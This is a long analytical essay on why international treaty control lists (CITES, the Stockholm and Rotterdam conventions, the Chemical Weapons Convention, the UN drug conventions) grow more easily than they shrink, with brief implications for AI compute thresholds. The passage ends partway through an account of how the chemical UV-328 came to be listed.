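# Why treaty control lists grow more easily than they shrink, and what this means for AI

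## What is a treaty control list, and how does an item get on or off it?

A treaty control list is the annex, schedule or appendix of an international agreement that names the items the agreement controls, such as chemicals, drugs, animal and plant species, or technologies. The main text of the treaty sets out what governments must do about those items, such as ban their production or require export permits. One of the longest lists belongs to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), which covers about 41,000 species in three appendices. Appendix I bars commercial international trade in wild specimens. Appendix II, which holds nearly all of the species, allows trade under permit.

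A common claim is that governments add items to such lists far more often than they remove them. This pattern is usually called a one-way ratchet, a term that also covers tightening controls but seldom loosening them. The claim matters for AI because an AI treaty would need some list of what it controls, and the technology changes within months.

### Why the items sit in an annex

Changing a treaty is slow by default. *Environmental Governance*, an entry on InforMEA, the United Nations' portal on environmental agreements, gives the general rule that an amendment needs the same formalities as the original treaty and, unless the text provides otherwise, the consent of all the parties. Even with a lower threshold, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) says its shipping conventions faced long delays, because amendments had to wait until a set share of the parties, for example two thirds,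 had accepted them. The IMO then introduced "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless a specified number of parties object first, so parties that don't respond no longer hold it up.

For similar reasons, negotiators put a treaty's obligations in the main text, where they are hard to alter, and the technical detail, which science and trade will make outdated, in an annex with a quicker amendment procedure. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, has both kinds of procedure. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, no negative votes and ratification by every state that voted for it, while a change to the annex on chemicals needs no ratification.

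In environmental treaties, the conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member states, usually makes changes to the list. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, traces this model to the agreements that followed the 1972 Stockholm Conference on the Human Environment, when drafters wanted more efficient and flexible management. These conferences usually meet every one or two years, though the CITES conference now meets about every three.

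In principle, an annex can shrink as easily as it grows. A procedure that lets governments add an item without renegotiating the whole treaty could also let them remove one.

### From proposal to entry into force

Suppose a government wants to list an industrial solvent under the *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, a treaty on chemicals that resist breakdown and travel far from where people release them. The Centre for International Law's text of the treaty sets out the steps in detail.

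The government sends a proposal to the treaty's secretariat, which checks that it contains the required information and forwards it to a committee of experts. The committee first checks the solvent against screening criteria. If the solvent meets them, the committee invites information from all parties and observers and writes a risk profile to assess whether the solvent's spread through the environment is likely to do enough harm to warrant global action. If so, the committee prepares a risk management evaluation, in which it compares possible control measures and takes social and economic considerations into account. It then recommends whether the conference of the parties should consider listing the solvent.

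Doubt favours listing at two points. The committee cannot stop a proposal at the risk profile stage for lack of full scientific certainty, and the conference must take its final decision "in a precautionary manner". A government can also resubmit a proposal that the committee has set aside. If the committee sets it aside again, the government can take it to the conference, which may overrule the experts.

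At the conference, the parties first try to reach consensus, meaning that no state formally objects. If every effort at consensus fails, a three-quarters supermajority of the parties present and voting can adopt the listing. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's formal records, then notifies all parties, and the listing takes effect one year later.

During that year a party may opt out by giving formal notice that the change will not bind it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2006) found that many environmental agreements use an opt-out procedure for amending their annexes. The Stockholm text adds a stronger protection by letting a state declare, when it joins, that no new listing will bind it until it separately ratifies that listing. The list can therefore be longer for one member than for another, and a government that dislikes a listing may have little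 reason to fight for its removal. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such exemptions. Once the parties approve a change to its chemicals annex, the change binds all of them, normally after 180 days.

### Four ways to loosen control

Delisting removes an item from the control list altogether. The treaty's controls on it end, although a national law may still apply.

A downgrade moves an item to a less strict list or category but keeps it under some control. CITES's *Overview of species under review* (2024) records three downgrades from Appendix I to Appendix II at the 2022 conference: the Mexican prairie dog, the short-tailed albatross and the Aleutian form of the Canada goose. This is a large change for traders, because a permit system replaces a ban on commercial trade. The total number of listed species stays the same, so anyone who only counts them will miss the change.

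An exemption permits a stated use of an item that stays listed, often for a limited time. Under the Stockholm Convention, a state registers for a specific exemption, which expires after five years unless the conference extends it for up to five more. Control therefore tightens by default, because a government that does nothing loses its permission. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the word differently. It lists whole families of related compounds and names a few members, such as fonofos, as "exemptions". Those compounds fall outside the family entry for every purpose and with no expiry date, so these exemptions are closer to delistings written in advance.

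The fourth method is to raise a numerical threshold. Many entries apply only above some quantity or concentration. The Stockholm entry for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, for example, covers even unintended contamination once the chemical makes up 1 percent of a mixture by weight. If the parties raised that figure to 5 percent, contaminated mixtures between the two values could escape control even though the chemical stayed on the list. Raising a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model, would likewise release every model between the old figure and the new one without delisting anything.

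### Three claims inside the word "ratchet"

People who call a list a ratchet may mean that the treaty has a procedure for adding items but none for removing them. The Stockholm Convention's article on listing, for example, sets out a multi-stage procedure for additions only. Whether governments can remove an item under the general power to amend the annexes is a separate legal question.

They may instead mean that a procedure exists but sets a harder test than the one for listing. CITES is the clearest case. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, the listing criteria as the parties revised them in 2013, a species that trade affects or may affect belongs in Appendix I if it meets, or is likely to meet, any one of several biological criteria. It can go there directly. The way out is longer:

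- No species may leave Appendix I for no listing at all. It must first move to Appendix II, and the parties must monitor the effect of trade on it for at least two intervals between conferences, which at the present rhythm is about six years.
- For the move to Appendix II, failing the Appendix I criteria is normally not enough. One of several safeguards must also hold, for example that traders do not want the species, or that the countries where it lives manage and enforce well enough to satisfy the conference.
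- No species should leave Appendix II if its removal would probably make it qualify for listing again in the near future.

Under the same resolution, governments should act in the best interest of conservation when they are uncertain. Uncertainty about a species therefore favours listing it and, later, keeping it listed. This is defensible because, if a control is keeping a population healthy, that health is weak evidence that the control is no longer needed. A trial period in Appendix II is a sensible way to find out. A harder test for removal can therefore be good design, and its existence does not show that a list contains items that should have been removed.

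The remaining possibility is that removal is about as open as listing, but governments seldom use it. The formal rules of the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, seem to make removal about this open. The convention's *Information archive of the chemicals recommended for listing in Annex III* describes a review committee that can recommend listing a chemical, or removing it when the listing may no longer be justified. The conference of the parties decides in either case.

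These claims call for different remedies. Drafters can add a missing procedure, and a conference can relax a test that is too strict. If a usable procedure exists but nobody uses it, the reason is probably what governments and experts stand to gain or lose by proposing a removal, and new rules may achieve little.

### Why raw counts mislead

Counts of additions and removals are hard to interpret as evidence that a list grows more easily than it shrinks. According to a baseline document from the CITES secretariat (2025), the number of species for which each conference adopted amendments to the appendices was 28 in 2010, 502 in 2013 and 591 in 2022. This rise doesn't mean that governments became twenty times as cautious, because one proposal can cover a whole genus or family, and a few broad proposals can account for most of a total. The totals also combine every kind of amendment, including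 downgrades and new listings. Even a count of additions alone, such as the 77 species in IISD's *CITES Marks 50th Anniversary, Grants Protection to 77 New Species*, an account of the conference in late 2025, doesn't show whether older entries still belong on the list.

A list also starts small, and this alone makes additions outnumber removals in its early years. Suppose 200 chemicals meet a treaty's criteria and the first list names 10 of them. The parties add 5 a year. Each year 1 percent of the listed chemicals stop qualifying, and the parties remove them all at once. In the first year additions outnumber removals by fifty to one, even though the procedure is unbiased. After thirty years the list holds about 137 chemicals, and additions still outnumber removals by more than three to one.

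An item that is still dangerous should stay on its list, so how often items should leave depends on what the list contains. A depleted bird population can recover within decades, but a poison remains toxic. Some criteria can never lapse. One criterion for the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the substance as a chemical weapon, which will always remain true. A complete absence of removals might therefore be entirely proper on a list of nerve agents, though it would be suspicious on a list of recovering species.

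The share of listed items that no longer meet the listing criteria is more telling, but it is rarely available because someone has to reassess old entries to obtain it. CITES comes closest to providing it. Its expert committees periodically review listed species, and the secretariat's baseline document reports that 27 percent of the species in reviews completed since the 2007 conference did not meet the criteria for their appendix.

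That share is substantial, but it does not show how much of the whole CITES list is obsolete. The committees of CITES choose what the rules call a "practical subset" of species to review, not a random sample. A species can also fail the criteria for its appendix because it belongs in a stricter one, and some of the 27 percent have moved since. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16)*, a review's result must go to the conference as a proposal before the list can change. If no country with the species in its territory will file the proposal, the treaty's depositary government does. The prairie dog, the albatross and the goose all went through this process. Some species chosen for review never get a result. In 2024 the secretariat proposed dropping eight from the review programme because no government had volunteered to study them.

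The criteria complicate the measure because an entry may have been wrong from the start. In CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations*, the parties acknowledge that they moved the African elephant to Appendix I in 1989 although some populations may not have met the criteria of the time. A toucan entered Appendix II by accident when the parties adopted a new reference work for bird names. An entry that looks obsolete can also be justified. The flying fox *Pteropus tokudae* is extinct, yet a working group agreed in principle to keep it in Appendix II because traders could otherwise use its name to move similar bats without permits. The CITES criteria allow a species to be listed because it resembles a controlled one, so a count of obsolete entries should not include this bat.

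## How many items have been added to treaty lists, and how many removed?

Additions outnumber delistings on every list below that has a usable count. The table covers CITES, the three chemical treaties, the two United Nations drug conventions, and the Convention on Migratory Species (CMS), which protects animals that cross national borders. The 1961 drug convention controls narcotics such as opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention controls psychotropic substances such as LSD, amphetamines and sedatives. A dash means there is no reliable, dated total, and "at least" means the count includes only known cases, so the full total may be higher.

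| Treaty | Starting size | Additions | Delistings | Downgrades | Decision rule | Removal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | About 35,000 species (before 1977) | About 6,200 species (to 2025) | Under 2% of listed species (to 2025) | 2 species at the 2025 conference; no overall total | Two thirds of parties voting | Yes, with a harder test than for listing |
| 1961 drug convention | – | – | – | At least 1 (2020) | Simple majority of commission members voting | Yes |
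| 1971 drug convention | 32 substances (1971) | – | At least 1 (1991) | At least 1 (1991) | Two thirds of all commission members | Yes |
| CMS | – | – | – | – | Two thirds of parties voting | Yes, with one extra condition |
| Stockholm Convention | 12 chemicals (2001) | 25 (to 2025) | 0 | 0 | Consensus, failing that three quarters | No separate procedure |
| Rotterdam Convention | 27 chemicals (1998) | 30 (to 2025) | 0 | None possible, as there is only one list | Consensus | Yes |
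| Chemical Weapons Convention | 43 entries (1993) | 4 (2019) | 0 | 0 | No objection, failing that a conference decision | Same as for additions |

In *Fifty years of CITES listings*, Watters and Cassey (2026) analysed every proposal since 1975 to add species to the two main CITES appendices. They count about 41,426 listed species in 2025 and date about 85 percent of the listings to before 1977, which leaves roughly 6,200 later additions. Fewer than 2 percent of listed species, or at most about 830, have ever been removed. Since 1977, governments have therefore added at least seven species for every one they removed.

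The list's starting size is uncertain. *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, a study of which species need trade controls, gives the opposite history, in which most of today's species were added after the treaty began. The two accounts may differ because of how species are counted, since a single entry can cover a whole plant family and orchids alone make up a large part of the list. If this study is right, the imbalance is even larger, with about 25 or more additions for each removal.

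### The Berne criteria

Governments filled the first CITES appendices before they had a written standard for what belonged there. At their first conference, in Berne in 1976, they adopted one resolution on listing and another on removal.

A species had to be currently threatened with extinction to enter Appendix I, but the evidence could be thin. Repeated scientific surveys were preferred. If there were none, a government could rely on a single survey, on reliable observers who were not scientists, or on reports from various sources of habitat destruction or heavy trade. If the species was in serious decline, the government needed to show only a probability of trade.

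To remove a species from the list, a government had to supply scientific evidence that the species could withstand the resulting trade. This evidence had to include a population survey and a trend that showed recovery.

Rosser, Haywood and Harris (2001), in *CITES*, a guide to amending the appendices from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), explain that some downgrades were "virtually impossible" because governments had put species in Appendix I without even minimal population data. To move a species out, they had to show that its status had improved, which they could not do if nobody had recorded its earlier status. A mistaken listing could therefore be harder to undo than a correct one. Suppose a government listed a lizard in 1975 on hearsay, and a survey ten years later found 100,000 of them. The survey would show that the lizard was common, but not that it had recovered,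 since it might always have been common.

The parties first worked around the problem with exceptions. From 1981 they allowed downgrades for ranching, in which farms rear animals taken from the wild, and from 1985 they allowed some downgrades under export quotas. By 1992 they had concluded that these exceptions were not enough. In a resolution reproduced in CITES's *New Criteria for Amendment of Appendices I and II*, they noted "the failure of mechanisms" for removing or moving wrongly listed species, and added that many listed species might not be threatened by commercial trade.

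Several southern African governments, led by Zimbabwe, had brought a more radical plan to the same conference. It would have set one standard of evidence for every change to the list, in either direction, but they withdrew it for lack of support. The parties agreed that removal was not working, but most did not want it to become as easy as listing.

### The 1994 criteria and their safeguards

Governments replaced the earlier criteria at Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 1994. The biological criteria for Appendix I now include a small population, a restricted range and a steep decline. The guideline was 5,000 individuals for a small population and 10,000 square kilometres for a restricted range. Rosser and colleagues concede that such cut-offs are "in a sense arbitrary", but report that the guidelines proved easier to apply than expected. Governments may use estimates and projections where surveys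 are missing.

The most important change for removal let a government show that a species did not currently meet the criteria, instead of having to prove that it had recovered from an unknown starting point. The 1985 survey of the hypothetical lizard would have helped a great deal under this rule.

The parties kept the test for removal harder than the test for listing, and they did so knowingly. The comments on the draft, which CITES published alongside it, record the bargaining:

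- Norway suggested that a species which no longer met the Appendix I criteria could leave the appendices altogether. The secretariat answered that the draft's precautionary measures ruled this out.
- The United States wanted any uncertainty to put a species in the stricter appendix. The secretariat replied that this might not always be the right measure, and proposed the milder "best interest" wording that the criteria still contain.
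- The draft said that species failing the Appendix II criteria "should be deleted". The United States preferred "may", and only subject to the precautionary measures.
- China warned that poorer countries have less money for monitoring, and that uncertainty should not therefore lead to strict controls.

China has a good point. If missing data count as a reason for control, the countries least able to pay for surveys will find it hardest to get a species off the list.

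The new criteria seem to have made removals easier for a while. At the next conference, in Harare in 1997, governments proposed more downgrades than ever before. These proposals outnumbered those to move species up to Appendix I, and fewer of them failed. One conference is limited evidence, especially as the host, Zimbabwe, was a leading advocate of wildlife trade, but the result fits the view that the Berne test had held removals back.

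Watters and Cassey found that no species listed in roughly the past 30 years had been downgraded or delisted. This could partly be a success of the 1994 criteria, since better-founded listings need fewer corrections, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also found that governments adopted many Appendix II listings without the support of the CITES secretariat or of IUCN and TRAFFIC, a wildlife trade monitoring organisation, which jointly assess the proposals. The experts may have been wrong about some of those species, but they were probably right about others.

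Genuine recoveries are also rare. According to *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, only about 1 percent of assessed species changed category each year between 2007 and 2024 on the Red List, IUCN's inventory of extinction risk. Between 5 and 33 percent of those changes reflected a real shift in the population. At those rates, fewer than one species in ten would genuinely change status in thirty years, and some of those would decline. A list that follows the condition of wild populations should therefore have few removals due to recovery.

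New information and revised classification, which account for most Red List changes, could also justify changing a species' CITES listing. *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*, a study of how treaties use the Red List, reports that IUCN has not assessed many Appendix I species as threatened. It also cautions that the two lists need not match, because CITES deals with trade and the Red List with extinction risk from any cause.

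### What happened in Samarkand

*Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of each proposal at the most recent conference, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025. Of the 50 proposals that remained after one was withdrawn, 34 proposed tighter control, 13 proposed looser control, and three were technical or mixed. The conference adopted 31 of the 34 proposals to tighten control and five of the 13 to loosen it.

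| Direction of proposal | Decided | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter control | 34 | 31 | 91% |
| Looser control | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Technical or mixed | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Some of the 31 passed only in a weaker form. Bolivia proposed listing a tarantula and 14 species that look like it, but the conference accepted only the tarantula. Tajikistan asked for the striped hyena to be listed in Appendix I, but the conference put it in Appendix II. Harris and colleagues count 77 newly listed species in all, while EnviroNews Nigeria's *CITES CoP20 concludes with roadmap to enhance wildlife trade regulation* (2025) gives 82 new listings. Most of the changes took effect on 5 March 2026, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026).

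The five proposals that loosened control were quite different from one another:

- The bontebok, a South African antelope, left Appendix II because its population had recovered.
- The Caribbean monk seal left Appendix I because it is probably extinct. It went directly, although the criteria normally require a period in Appendix II first. There would have been no trade to monitor.
- The Guadalupe fur seal moved from Appendix I to Appendix II as its numbers grew.
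- Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer, made the same move, but with an export quota of zero for wild specimens traded commercially.
- The saiga, a Central Asian antelope, stayed in Appendix II, but Kazakhstan may resume trade under strict conditions. Its herds had grown from 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million.

Only the bontebok was delisted because it had recovered. The podocarp's downgrade seems to have changed little for traders, because it came with a quota. When other governments proposed the same kind of quota for giant guitarfishes, a group of rays, opponents including Canada, Japan and China objected that it would in effect put the fish in Appendix I. Counting such downgrades overstates how much controls have loosened.

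The low success rate of the 13 proposals should also be interpreted with some care. Three came from Namibia, which wanted to sell rhino horn and ivory, probably the most contested trade under the treaty. The conference adopted five of the other ten. That is still far below the rate for tighter controls, but the gap may partly reflect which proposals governments chose to make, since an unpopular proposal can fail on its merits.

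The decision to keep the peregrine falcon in Appendix I is harder to explain on the merits. Canada proposed moving it to Appendix II, and supporters including the United Kingdom and China argued that it no longer met the biological criteria for Appendix I. BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, told the meeting that current data still put the bird in the Red List's lowest risk category. Opponents, including the European Union, called the global data insufficient. New Zealand suggested a zero quota for commercial trade in wild birds as a compromise, but the proposal still lost by 61 votes to 74. The *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021) from IWMC, a group that favours sustainable use of wildlife, recommended adopting the same proposal when Canada made it at the 2016 conference.

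Watters and Cassey found that 77 percent of resubmitted proposals to list species eventually passed, typically after three or four conferences. They give no matching figure for downgrades, so the proposal to downgrade the falcon may also pass eventually if it is resubmitted.

### A downgrade followed over time

The African elephant shows how little a downgrade can change. In 1989 the parties moved the whole species to Appendix I, and in the same decision set up a panel of experts to review proposals to move a country's elephants back to Appendix II. No other species had such a panel. It would examine whether the population was viable and well managed, and whether the country's controls could keep illegal ivory out of legal trade.

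In 1997 the conference used the new criteria to move the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II. South Africa's followed in 2000. Elephants elsewhere in Africa stayed in Appendix I, so the species is now listed in both appendices, and the number of downgrades depends on whether one counts species or populations.

The four countries still cannot trade ivory freely, because notes attached to the entry limit what they may sell. A one-off sale of stockpiled ivory in 2008 hardened opposition to further sales, because some governments believe it stimulated poaching and made smuggling easier to hide. In Samarkand, Namibia asked the parties to lift the conditions on its elephants so that it could sell its registered raw ivory, and lost by 22 votes to 81. The same conference recognised the African forest elephant as a separate species and kept it entirely in Appendix I. Nearly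 three decades after the downgrade, the southern populations are still in Appendix II, but trade in ivory, their main commercial product, is still largely banned.

Namibia's white rhinos are a similar case. The Government of Canada's *Outcomes of species proposals* reports that Botswana and Namibia asked in 2022 to move them to Appendix II for trade in live animals and hunting trophies. The conference agreed only after the proponents removed hunting trophies from the proposal and limited the live trade to conservation within the animal's natural range in Africa. The rhinos are treated as an Appendix I species for all other purposes.

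### A list that one government can shorten

CITES Appendix III works without a vote. A government can list species that it protects at home and ask other countries to help control the trade, and it can later withdraw them. Watters and Cassey, in *Strengthening Global Trade Regulation Through Targeted Listings on CITES Appendix III*, report that governments have added 2,203 species to the appendix since 1975. In January 2024, the appendix held 519 species.

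About three quarters of the species that entered Appendix III have left it. Some moved to the stricter appendices, but many of the removals loosened control. Ghana alone removed 114 bird species in 2007, according to Silent Forest's *CITES Appendix III matters*, a campaign page on the songbird trade. Those and the other species deleted at the time had made up 70.7 percent of the bird trade in the CITES database, so recorded trade later fell partly because records were missing.

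The comparison with Appendices I and II shows that entries can leave a wildlife list in large numbers when the government that made them can also withdraw them. It does not isolate the effect of that power, because the species and obligations also differ.

### The drug conventions

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations body of 53 elected member states, decides on changes to the drug conventions' lists for all the parties, who do not vote as a full conference. It acts on advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews each substance's medical use and its potential for abuse and dependence. The committee can recommend a listing, a move between schedules or a delisting.

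Under the 1961 convention, the commission may accept or reject a WHO recommendation but cannot replace it with its own decision. Under the 1971 convention, the commission must accept WHO's findings on medical and scientific questions, but it may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and so reach a different result.

The voting rules apply equally to additions and removals. A simple majority of the members voting can change the 1961 schedules. Changing the 1971 schedules requires the votes of two thirds of all members, or 36 of 53, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This makes every change difficult, including a new listing.

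The 1971 convention began with 32 substances in four schedules, from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule IV. The commission has removed few substances since. It listed propylhexedrine, a decongestant in nasal inhalers, in 1986 and removed it in 1991. That year it also moved dronabinol, a form of the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, from Schedule I to Schedule II. WHO's committee later recommended moving dronabinol to a still less strict schedule, but the commission did not do so.

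Transfers to stricter schedules are easier to find. The commission moved the sedative methaqualone from Schedule IV to Schedule II, and later did the same with GHB. It also moved flunitrazepam, another sedative, from Schedule IV to Schedule III. The commission has loosened controls too, though apparently seldom. These cases are not a full tally, so they cannot be used to calculate a ratio.

The 1961 convention numbers its schedules differently. Schedule I carries the standard strict controls, and Schedule IV lists some of the same drugs as particularly dangerous. In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis out of Schedule IV, but left it in Schedule I.

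National law can add to the difficulty. *Trimming tiers*, a paper on how the United States classifies dangerous pathogens, compares this with American drug scheduling. It finds that a drug's schedule is hard to change, partly because of international law and partly because a change requires large clinical trials. American authorities have changed schedules and removed drugs with significant effort, and the paper credits mainly clearly stated criteria for these changes. It does not examine the treaties, but a government bound by a treaty schedule has less freedom to relax its own.

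### Migratory species and the chemical treaties

The CMS lists endangered species in Appendix I and species that would benefit from international agreements in Appendix II. According to a Council of Europe document, any conference of the parties may add species or populations to either appendix or remove them. A species can be in both appendices at once, so one removed from Appendix I may remain in Appendix II. A total that counts species and populations together would mean little.

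The test for removing a species from Appendix I is slightly harder to meet than the test for adding one. To list a species, the parties need reliable evidence that it is endangered. To remove it, they need reliable evidence that it is no longer endangered, and must also find that losing protection is unlikely to endanger it again. The CITES rule is stricter because it requires a trial period on another list.

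The Stockholm Convention's list has grown from 12 chemicals to 37 with no removals, though in 2025 the parties loosened the entry for UV-328, a plastic additive, by adding an exemption. The Rotterdam Convention's list has grown from 27 chemicals to 57, also with no removals. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list began with 43 entries and has gained only four, through the changes of 2019.

### Which ratchet each list shows

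The CITES record is the strongest evidence that removal faces a harder test than listing. The Berne criteria made some removals nearly impossible, and the 1994 criteria deliberately kept a milder version of this imbalance. But formal rules do not explain everything, since governments in Samarkand rejected eight proposals for looser control and only three for tighter control. The CMS also has a harder test for removal, but there is no reliable count to show whether that test has kept species on the list.

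The Stockholm Convention is the one case of a missing procedure, at least in the sense that its detailed steps cover only additions.

Both drug conventions require the same majority to remove an item as to add one, but removal is rarely used. The Rotterdam Convention also has an article on removal, but nothing has ever been removed under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a usable removal procedure and no removals either, but its record is only weak evidence that lists grow more easily than they shrink, because its lists have changed so few times and some of its criteria can never lapse.

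## Can a chemical be taken off the Stockholm Convention's lists?

The parties can legally remove a chemical by amending the annex that lists it, with the same majority they need to add one. The convention lacks a delisting procedure only in the sense that it sets no criteria for removal and gives no expert body the task of recommending one. No government seems to have tried to remove a chemical. The nearest case is Ethiopia's request in 2024 to loosen the entry for UV-328, a plastic additive, for use in aircraft. The other parties agreed, but so reluctantly that an outright removal would probably meet strong resistance.

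The convention lists chemicals in three annexes. Governments must end the production and use of chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce releases of those in Annex C, which form unintentionally in processes such as burning waste.

### Article 8 covers additions only

The detailed procedure is in Article 8, which in the Centre for International Law's text has the title "Listing of chemicals in Annexes A, B and C". None of its five stages has a counterpart for a chemical that is already on a list:

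1. **Proposal.** The article has no provision for proposing a removal.
2. **Screening.** The criteria, in Annex D, concern persistence, build-up in living tissue, long-range transport and harm. If new research showed that a listed chemical fails them, there would be no proposal for the committee to set aside, and the entry would stand.
3. **Risk profile.** The committee has no duty to return later to its judgement that the likely harm warrants global action.
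4. **Risk management evaluation.** The committee weighs costs before the listing, and a later rise in the cost of a ban does not trigger a new evaluation.
5. **Decision.** The conference decides, in a precautionary manner, whether to list a chemical. It never has to decide whether to keep one listed.

Also, governments can appeal the committee's decision on a chemical only when the committee refuses to advance it. If the refusal comes after the risk profile, a government can first ask the conference to have more information collected for up to a year. A government that thinks the committee wrongly advanced a chemical can only argue against the listing when the conference decides.

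### Removal by amendment

Parties can delist a chemical by amending the convention's annexes under Articles 21 and 22. Any party may propose a change to Annex A, B or C, and the secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the conference. As with a listing, the parties decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters vote, and then have a year to opt out. They have voted this way at least once, in 2015, to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection.

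This procedure does not limit amendments to additions, and the parties have accepted Article 22 as a way to alter existing entries. The UK Government's *Amendments Annexes Stockholm Convention Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) reproduces a 2019 decision that amended the entry for PFOS, a chemical used in fire-fighting foams and metal plating. In 2025 the parties amended the entry for UV-328 in the same way. These decisions make it difficult to argue that Article 8 is the only proper route for deciding which chemicals the annexes contain, and that a removal outside it would be invalid. They do not settle the point, because both changed what an entry permits and left the chemical on the list.

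A removal would therefore be lawful, but its sponsor would have little guidance on what to prove. It is unclear whether showing that the chemical breaks down faster than the committee believed would be enough, or whether the sponsor would have to show that nobody would start making it again. Without criteria, opponents could always ask for more evidence. The treaty also does not settle which side should get the benefit of the doubt, but its objective refers to the precautionary approach, so most governments would probably keep the listing if they were unsure.

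The parties could fill this gap without amending the main text. The conference sets the review committee's terms of reference and can give it new tasks, so it could ask the committee to report on whether a listed chemical still qualifies. In a decision available on InforMEA, the conference has already adopted criteria for reviewing entries in the register where states record the exemptions they use, but no equivalent criteria exist for the listings themselves.

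Changing the screening criteria would be harder than removing a chemical. A three-quarters majority could remove a chemical, even one that meets every criterion, but amending the criteria in Annex D requires consensus, so a single government can block a change.

### If some states opted out of a delisting

Suppose the parties vote to delist a pesticide, and 36 of the convention's 186 parties opt out. For those 36, the pesticide stays in Annex A. They must still ban its production and use, and may import it only for safe disposal or for a use that the annex still permits them. The other 150 have no further duty under the treaty concerning that pesticide, and may make it, spray it and sell it to one another.

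Trade between the two groups would be awkward. The convention treats a state that "has not agreed to be bound" with respect to a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. The drafters evidently meant states that refuse a listing, and the 150 did once agree to this one, but the same treatment would probably apply to them. A state that kept the listing could then export the pesticide to one of the 150 only if an exemption was still in effect and the buyer certified each year that it would minimise releases. If no party still had an exemption, it could export the pesticide only for disposal. One of the 150 would have no treaty duty to stop a shipment to a state that kept the listing, so customs officers in the importing state would have to catch it.

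If a chemical were delisted, doing nothing would have different effects for different parties. Some declared on joining that an amendment binds them only once they ratify it, so the ban would continue to apply to them until they ratified the delisting. For all the others, the ban would lapse after a year unless they objected.

A government would have no obvious reason to opt out of a delisting, since it could keep a national ban anyway. Opting out would preserve its duties under Article 6 to find and destroy old stockpiles and waste. A developing country might also keep a claim to international money for this work, because richer parties must help pay for meeting treaty obligations. But the country would still receive pollution from countries that dropped the ban, because these chemicals travel long distances, which is why the convention covers them.

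For this reason the opt-out works much better for a government that dislikes a listing than for one that dislikes a delisting. A government that opts out of a listing can keep using the chemical whatever the others do, while one that dislikes a delisting depends on the others' restraint, so it has a stronger reason to fight the change at the conference.

### How exemptions close

A second ratchet in the convention applies to exemptions. Each exemption in the annex covers a type of use, such as putting the insecticide chlordane in roads to kill termites, and a state must register to use it. Once no party remains registered for a type of use, Article 4(9) bars new registrations for it. The closed exemption stays in the annex, printed in grey. In 2015 the parties went further with PFOS and cancelled six of its twelve specific exemptions because no state had registered for them.

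Under this rule, lack of use counts as evidence of lack of need, which is usually reasonable. If no government has asked for permission to put a pesticide under roads, the world can probably manage without that use. The reasoning fails when a use is discovered late, because a government that finds the chemical in an imported product after the exemption has closed cannot reopen it by registering, and must persuade the conference to amend the annex.

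The convention contains no similar assumption about bans. If every country stopped making and using a chemical, its exemptions would close but its listing would remain. This difference is partly justified, because the duties on stockpiles and waste depend on the listing, so it can still be useful when nobody makes the chemical. When the parties chose the first twelve chemicals, most countries had already phased them out, and the main remaining task was to find and destroy what was left.

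Exemptions still in use are easier to extend. In 2025 South Korea asked for more time to use fire-fighting foams containing PFOS and a related chemical, PFOA. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), South Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these foams, but still held stocks it might need for large fires at petrochemical plants or airports. The European Union supported the request because the request followed the agreed review process and the extension would apply only to South Korea.

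*2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows environmental talks, reports that many delegates worried about the precedent and some wanted to narrow or shorten the exemption. A working group took up the request on 2 May, and the conference adopted the decision later that day. South Korea may use the foams until 2 June 2030, four years beyond the previous deadline.

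The insecticide DDT has remained in permitted use for longer. It is listed in Annex B, which lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects where no equally effective and efficient alternative is available. This permission has no fixed end date, but the parties regularly review whether they still need it. At the 2025 conference, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still relied on DDT against malaria and could not give it up that year. The conference concluded that the need remained "only in a few specific settings", and will review it again at its next meeting, in 2027.

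These reviews show that the parties can routinely revisit old decisions using evidence from the countries concerned. But they examine only the permission. The DDT review can end with the permission continuing or with a complete ban, but it does not consider whether DDT should be on the list at all. The review of the exemption for a PFOA-related compound used to make a pharmaceutical ingredient is limited in the same way. Each registered state was asked, in a decision available on InforMEA, to justify its continued need for the exemption by 1 December 2025. States therefore have to justify keeping a permission, without anyone having to justify keeping the chemical listed.

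### How UV-328 joined the list

Manufacturers add UV-328 to plastics and coatings to absorb ultraviolet light, which would otherwise discolour or weaken them. Dubrova and Allan (2025), in *Summary of the 21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, recount its path through the committee. In January 2021 the experts agreed that it met the screening criteria, although some questions remained about how it travels. One suggested route was inside ocean plastic debris and seabirds. These doubts led the committee to prepare guidance on long-range transport. A year later the committee concluded that UV-328 warranted global action.

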